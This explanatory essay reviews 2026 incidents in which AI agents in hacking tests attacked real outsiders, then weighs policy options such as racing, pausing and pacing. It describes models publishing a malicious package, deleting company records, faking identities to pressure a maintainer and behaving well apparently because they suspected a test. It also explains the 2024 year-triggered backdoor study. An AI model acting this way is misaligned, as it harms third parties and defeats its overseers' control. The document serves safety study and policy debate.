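Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026. In all of them, Claude was doing an exercise called "capture the flag", in which a hacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is normal in these tests, and the instructions did not specify which systems Claude could attack.

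- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target, which had the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
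- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it worked out that they were real. This was probably luck, because the model usually carried on when researchers reran the test.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

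In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its view after rerunning parts of the tests with different evidence. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5's surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It could not find a single root cause in the training, and its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe.

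Anthropic found no goals in these incidents beyond the task the testers had assigned, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Only the methods were unwanted, which is much milder than misalignment as Grace defines it, where the AI's goal is the bad outcome itself.

### The British case

A separate case in July involved deception. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

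In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. UK AISI found that the activity had caused no harm, but thought that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. It said the agents behaved this way because the task was hard, some instructions wrongly implied that it had no permitted solution, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. Yet some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had the instructions they needed to solve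 it properly.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 attempts, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 attempts. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 combined attempts.

Other companies had similar problems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part. In September OpenAI reported six more cases of misalignment, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting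 'AI misalignment'* (2026).

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos is less alarmed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But isolation failed at more than one leading company within months, and a company cannot cut off an agent's internet access if the agent needs it to do its job.

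### How often do models exceed their limits?

To find out whether the British case was a fluke, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else, and the reason it usually gave when it did not.

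| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
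| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

The newest Claude models had low rates, but they also suspected much more often that they were taking an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra might attack less often in a real network than it did in the test, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

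The researchers also replayed the July case in a simulation, adding 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every run. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A company that checks a model's values by asking it questions could therefore get reassuring answers from a model that behaves badly when carrying out tasks.

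### METR's reviews

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the new rating in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker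 than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is much less useful if people still disagree months later about whether a model has crossed it. Outside checks of this kind are also new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside four leading companies, began only that February.

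### Does the record predict the future?

Misuse by states has done more harm than AI acting on its own. Three state hacking campaigns that used AI agents targeted about 250 organisations in total, and Russia uses AI to guide drones that kill people. The accidental break-ins by AI systems acting on their own reached far fewer organisations, no one is known to have died in them, and the harm to democracies was minor.

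That comparison partly reflects opportunity, because states attack every day, while the accidents needed a mistake or an unusually permissive test. Six of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents came from a set of about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 23,500. In the British test, where every agent had internet access, the rate was one in 12. The exercises and models also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of internet access alone. But it does show that a low overall rate is a poor guide to how agents behave when they have both a difficult goal and a way to reach the internet.

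More capable models would make both dangers worse, but the two have been limited by different things so far. Russia and China could already do more damage than they do, and they hold back because they fear retaliation or have nothing to gain. Those reasons will still apply when their AI improves, though perhaps less strongly. If METR is right, lack of ability is the main thing that has kept misaligned models from causing a catastrophe, and that limit weakens with every new generation.

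These incidents do not show that a catastrophe is likely. A model that breaks rules to finish an exercise differs from one that seeks power for itself, and nobody has found the latter in these incidents. Training may also improve faster than capability. In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The incidents are good evidence that capable models can ignore limits while pursuing a task, but weak evidence, in either direction, about whether future models will try to escape human control.

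### When a state's agents exceed their orders

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a hostile state's hackers do tell agents to carry out cyberattacks, and they give them a hard goal, an open internet connection and no safeguards. Conditions were much the same in the tests that went wrong.

If a state sent one agent against each of 200 organisations, and the agents exceeded their orders as often as they did in the British test, about 16 would do something their operators did not want. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the state might use a different model and supervise it more closely. But even one mistake could cause serious harm. An agent ordered only to map a power company's network might shut down a substation, or attack a foreign hospital with a name like the target's.

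The victim would see a deliberate attack, and the attacking government might not know what its agents had done. The government could also falsely claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials, including soldiers and spies, even when they exceed their instructions. Applying the same rule to officials who deploy AI agents would give governments a reason to supervise them, but it would not help a president decide within an hour whether a blackout was intentional.

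### Races and hidden loyalties

Competition can lead to accidents that no competitor wants. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

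Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and was about to join METR, sees the same pressure among AI companies. He wrote that competition pushes all of them "to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would hurt them too much. Rivalry between states adds to this pressure, so hostile states can make misalignment more likely without attacking anybody. An American company that delays a model for six months of safety work may lose its lead to a Chinese one, and a general may accept an unreliable weapon because he expects the enemy to have a faster one.

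A hidden loyalty combines misuse and misalignment in another way. Someone secretly trains a model to serve them, for example by inserting flaws in any software it writes for a particular government. To the user it looks like misalignment, but a person intended the harm. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this is technically possible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

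It can be hard to tell a planted loyalty from a side effect of training. CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time, but 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The company did not conclude that this was deliberate, and it may be an unplanned effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. There is no confirmed public case of a state planting a loyalty in a widely used model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" in its own models as low.

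### An AI that always obeys

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days. A ruler whose drones and surveillance systems always obeyed would have less to fear from such refusals.

AI that obeys the state, with no misalignment, would also make repression cheaper. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 citizens, and had many more informers. AI that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with far fewer staff. It could also endanger other countries, though less directly, by letting an invader hold conquered territory with fewer soldiers.

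### Would solving alignment make misuse worse?

Safer AI would arguably be more dangerous in the wrong hands. Alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and hackers would also want that reliability. In the Chinese campaign of 2025 that Anthropic described, the operators had to check Claude's work for mistakes. An agent that made none would let the same operators attack more targets with better control.

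But it matters whose intentions the model follows. Those hackers had to trick Claude into helping them. A better-aligned model would follow its developer's limits more closely and might be harder to trick. A state that trains its own model, or retrains one it has downloaded, can use the same alignment techniques to make the model obey the state.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects could balance. Attackers make 100 attempts, half with models that companies control and half with open-weight models. The companies' models comply with 80% of requests, the open-weight models comply with all of them, and 40% of the attempts that go ahead succeed. That makes 16 + 20 = 36 successes. Better alignment then raises the success rate to 60%, but the companies' models comply with only 20% of requests. The total is still 6 + 30 = 36. If the attackers respond by using only open-weight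 models, the total rises to 60.

The claim is partly right, and most convincing for models that a hostile state runs itself, but it probably exaggerates what alignment research contributes. Customers pay for agents that follow instructions without inventing results, so companies already have a reason to build them. Hackers will get more dependable agents even if nobody works on safety. Research on making agents refuse harmful orders and read evidence honestly has less commercial value, and it is the part of alignment research that hinders attackers.

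Leaving alignment unsolved would be a poor defence against hostile states, because attackers can do great damage with a tool they cannot control, as the hackers behind NotPetya did.

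## Which risk should policy put first?

A government can usually address both the danger from hostile states and the danger from AI that nobody controls, since the same budget can pay for hospital generators and alignment research. It has to decide which danger comes first when the two call for opposite policies, above all on the speed of AI development. American companies should build stronger models as fast as they can if China is the greater danger, but slow down if the models themselves are.

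### Stay ahead of hostile states

The case for speed starts from America's short lead over China. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, put it at six to nine months in June 2026 and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The next month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a programming leaderboard that no Chinese model had led before. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks called this concerning and used it to argue for light regulation.

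People who share his view expect the country with the best AI to find software flaws first, build better drones and write rules that others follow. Beijing doesn't have to slow down just because Washington does. American restraint would also do little to stop hackers who use Chinese models. Lee wrote that the Chinese state-linked groups tracked by TeamT5 more than doubled their attacks after they turned to DeepSeek and other open models.

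Anthropic wants a slowdown but accepts part of this argument. In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, it argued that democracies will set the rules for AI if they protect their advantage in computing power, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed in that case.

In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that regulation is not why China is catching up. That seems right, since the United States had hardly any AI regulation while the gap narrowed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the race with China to a change in American thinking. In 2021 and 2022, officials worried about misuse of advanced AI in general. They then narrowed their concern to China, which made outrunning China look like the answer.

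A lead is also worth less if the leader cannot control its own models. Sacks thinks such fears are overblown, and said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would let worried companies slow down on their own and rely on product liability to discipline the rest. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a model did $5 trillion of damage and its maker were worth $1 trillion, other people would bear the remaining $4 trillion.

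### Stop before anyone loses control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think it makes no difference which country wins. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task.

They argue that developers adjust a model until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, and those humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might have goals equally far from what its makers intended. It could kill people without hating them, simply because it had other uses for the land and energy they live on. Its makers would get only one attempt, since they could not correct a system that had already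 outmanoeuvred them.

If that is true, a race against China is the most likely way for everyone to die, Americans included. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that stops the work everywhere. The treaty would put even small clusters of advanced chips under international monitoring, and its members would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it.

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström also wants a stop. He compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not remove the danger. When Anthropic later announced how much it would slow down, he decided that slowing to 85 was a closer comparison (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

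Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a more conditional view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

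The argument for a halt depends on predictions about systems that nobody has built. The break-ins of 2026 support its claim that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but not its claim about hidden goals, because the models were trying to finish the tasks they had been given.

A halt would also be hard to enforce. A Fudan University analysis of an earlier proposal for a conditional pause concluded that the pause would need both the United States and China to take part, with effective verification. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. But methods keep improving, so developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same ability. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight top 2024 chips, which fit in one server. A treaty loose enough for inspectors to check might miss dangerous work, and catching that work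 would require very intrusive inspections.

### Prepare for any attacker

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both racing to develop AI and halting its development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They would focus policy on resilience instead.

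They use phishing as an example. A request for a polite email about an invoice looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a thief, because the harm lies in the link and the list of recipients. A good email filter therefore helps more than making the model safer. The same is true of the French blood service. Its second temperature monitor would have saved its stock whether the intruder was an Iranian officer, a bored teenager or an AI agent that had strayed from a test.

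Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that restriction concentrates power and that, if everyone depends on those companies' safeguards, one failure exposes everyone.

Resilience suits disasters that a society survives and learns from. It helps much less against a lost war or a permanent loss of control, because nobody can apply the lesson afterward. The assumption of slow change also fits defenders better than attackers. Vapor Panda deployed new agents worldwide within days, while many utilities need years to replace a controller. Still, the confirmed damage from that campaign was modest, and resilience is the only policy here that does not require knowing who the next attacker will be.

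### Power grabs at home

A foreign state has to get past a democracy's defences, whereas a president, a general or the head of an AI company is already inside them. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without it.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup possible. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to models that plan, hack and persuade much better than anyone else's. They want AI systems in government to refuse to help with a coup, independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest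 models.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments because they run the data centres, have the most expertise and may influence millions of users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

This position conflicts with the first more than it seems to. A single national AI project might beat China sooner, but it would put the strongest models under one chain of command. The American framework of 2026 already gives officials a say in who may use restricted models, without published rules for those decisions.

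No existing AI can replace an army, and an elected leader with enough loyal officers could attempt a coup without AI. Someone who fears Beijing most could also argue that Americans would find it easier to remove a bad president than a foreign power. But a successful coup would be severe because it would end elections whose results people accept. Hostile states would struggle to do that from abroad, so it is odd that most public argument about AI and democracy is about foreigners.

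### A calculation with invented numbers

The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. If there is a 20% chance that hostile states use AI to do 10 units of harm, a programme of better defences that cut that chance by a tenth would reduce the expected loss by 0.2 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.2 units. If there is also a 2% chance of losing control of AI, which would do 1,000 units of harm, a slowdown that cut that chance by a hundredth would reduce the expected loss by the same amount, 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.2 units.

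The two policies are equally good, even though the expected loss is 20 units from losing control of AI and only 2 from hostile states. Additional money should not automatically go toward the larger danger, because a policy may do little to reduce it.

| What changes | Better defences save | The slowdown saves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The chance of losing control is 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
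| The chance of losing control is 10% | 0.2 | 1 |
| State attacks cost 100, because they include a lost war | 2 | 0.2 |
| Losing control costs 10,000, because future generations count | 0.2 | 2 |
| The slowdown cuts the chance by a tenth | 0.2 | 2 |

The chance of harm from hostile states can rise at most fivefold, from 20% to certainty. Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so the ranking depends much more on that chance. The effect of a slowdown is almost as uncertain.

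The table also treats the policies as separate, which opponents of a slowdown would dispute. If slowing down let China pull ahead and raised the chance of harm from 20% to 25%, it would add 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units of expected harm and remove only 0.2. To break even, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of losing control by 2.5% of its value, instead of 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences, so in their view such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. The objection is strong against anyone who presents the 2% as a finding. But a government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to slow down, and its decision will imply a rough estimate.

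### What experts expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, estimated the likelihood of several dangers up to 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.55% | 0.07% |
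| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity | 8% | 4% |

Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause the smaller catastrophe. The ranking of two dangers can therefore depend on how bad an event must be to count. In the calculation above, the slowdown saves 0.3 units and comes first if we replace the 2% with 3%, but it saves about 0.04 units and comes second if we use 0.38%.

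The tournament's questions did not separate AI that people misuse from AI that escapes their control, so the forecasts cannot show which is worse. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT was released.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked researchers how much concern specific scenarios deserved. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups making powerful tools and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations were both at 73%. Catastrophe from an AI system with badly set goals was not in the top five. These answers are compatible with the same researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of power, because a likely moderate harm can deserve as much concern as an unlikely enormous one.

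The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, but does not rank them. It counts loss of control as a malfunction. The experts found that state-linked attackers were already using AI, whereas current systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of control would require. They disagreed widely about whether future systems would have them. The report came out in February, and the break-ins of that summer would probably have strengthened its section on malfunctions.

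### Slowing down without stopping

According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace", or slow down, automated AI research through international coordination. They did not ask for an immediate stop.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement), and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had persistently attacked targets nobody had given them. Amodei, who sees unreleased models but also has a commercial interest in selling them, worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, tens of times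 the highest estimates for NotPetya.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future models.

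Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that tighter chip controls can slow China down too.

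In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and raising the limit as safeguards improve. Altman and Brockman's reason is that even if alignment succeeds, people may be unable to oversee something they cannot understand, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

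Such a limit needs a measure, and a single score for general ability could miss gains in specific abilities. A company could stay under the limit and still build a model that was much better at hacking.

### Objections to the pacing plans

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he says large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits, but the many businesses adapting small models cannot. A law that applied only above a high threshold would address most of this objection, but it would exempt small downloadable models, which safety advocates consider dangerous. Fortune (2026) replies more simply in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

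Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf wants regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the rules is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is weaker against the November plan, which would give the final decision to the government.

Lifland's complaint is that the measures would buy very little time. His group's model estimates these delays:

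| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

These are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by six weeks. Lifland thinks this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

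In September Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. On Lifland's figures, his proposed wait would provide less than half a year. It would also use up much of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks described if China did not slow down at all. China probably would slow somewhat, because its companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. The wait on its own therefore looks like an acceptable risk, but getting the time Amodei wants would require China's agreement or a much longer delay.

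Congress had passed no such law by early December. Six American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, offered another way to slow the race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rivals have a reason to stop any country that gets close to superintelligence, because that country may dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and they may all suffer if it loses control.

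Rival states could first spy on a country's AI project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every country expects sabotage, none gains from rushing. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, and building more chips and drones at home.

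The idea takes both dangers seriously and does not depend on trust. But a threat works only if each side knows what will trigger it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted in 2025 that the nuclear comparison holds, partly because rivals may be unable to see how advanced a project is. METR's reviewers had inside access and still could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. A Chinese spy might be no more certain, and a government that cannot tell how far a rival has got may strike too early or too late.

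Sabotage can also spread. A data centre may share its power supply with a city, so an attack on the data centre could black out the city. Russia or North Korea could cite the doctrine as an excuse for attacking Western infrastructure they already wanted to damage. Deterrence by sabotage would probably involve constant low-level hacking, with many chances for a mistake, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that nobody uses.

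### Where the measures conflict

The four positions differ on open-weight models. Anyone worried about hostile states or loss of control has reason to restrict them. Narayanan and Kapoor value them because small defenders can use them and because they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. An American ban would do little against Chinese hackers, who already have Chinese models, and would somewhat hinder American defenders. The case for a ban is much stronger if China agrees to one too, or if an American model is clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

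Cooperation with China is the harder conflict. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The next talks were due in November (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Within a week of the agreement, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so he apparently prefers an emergency channel to joint work.

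He has some reason for caution, since research that makes agents more reliable would also help the Chinese army. But information about how tests failed is much less useful to an attacker. IFP recommends a middle course, in which the two governments write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance, so that a deal is possible later.

Anthropic would secure the lead first and negotiate from strength, while Lifland would pause first to show good faith. Cold War history gives Anthropic's order only limited support, because the first agreements to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. Tighter chip controls may also make Beijing less willing to talk. When Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared in June, Fudan University read it as a plan for a coalition of democracies to control chips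 and lead the global competition. A Chinese official who reads it that way may see a later offer of safety talks as part of that competition.

### Measures that serve both aims

Protecting model weights helps prevent both a Chinese spy from copying a model and a model from copying itself, because either would have to move a very large file out of the same building. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic said it postponed its next training run mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Supporters of any of the four positions could approve of that delay, though those who fear domestic power grabs would want someone outside the company to oversee the models it was guarding.

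Outside testers can use the same set of exercises to measure how much a model would help a hacker and how often it exceeds its instructions. The British test of July 2026 produced evidence on both. Evaluators embedded in a company also watch how it trains and uses its models, including those it never releases. But each evaluator is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit, so they need the same vetting as employees.

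Incident reports help because the victim of an AI agent often cannot tell whether a spy sent it or a test went wrong. A company that must report both kinds of event quickly can warn other victims before anyone knows the cause. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could also help in a crisis, if one side needed to explain that its agent had exceeded its orders. The other side would want logs of what the operators had told the agent to do, but neither government has yet promised to keep them.
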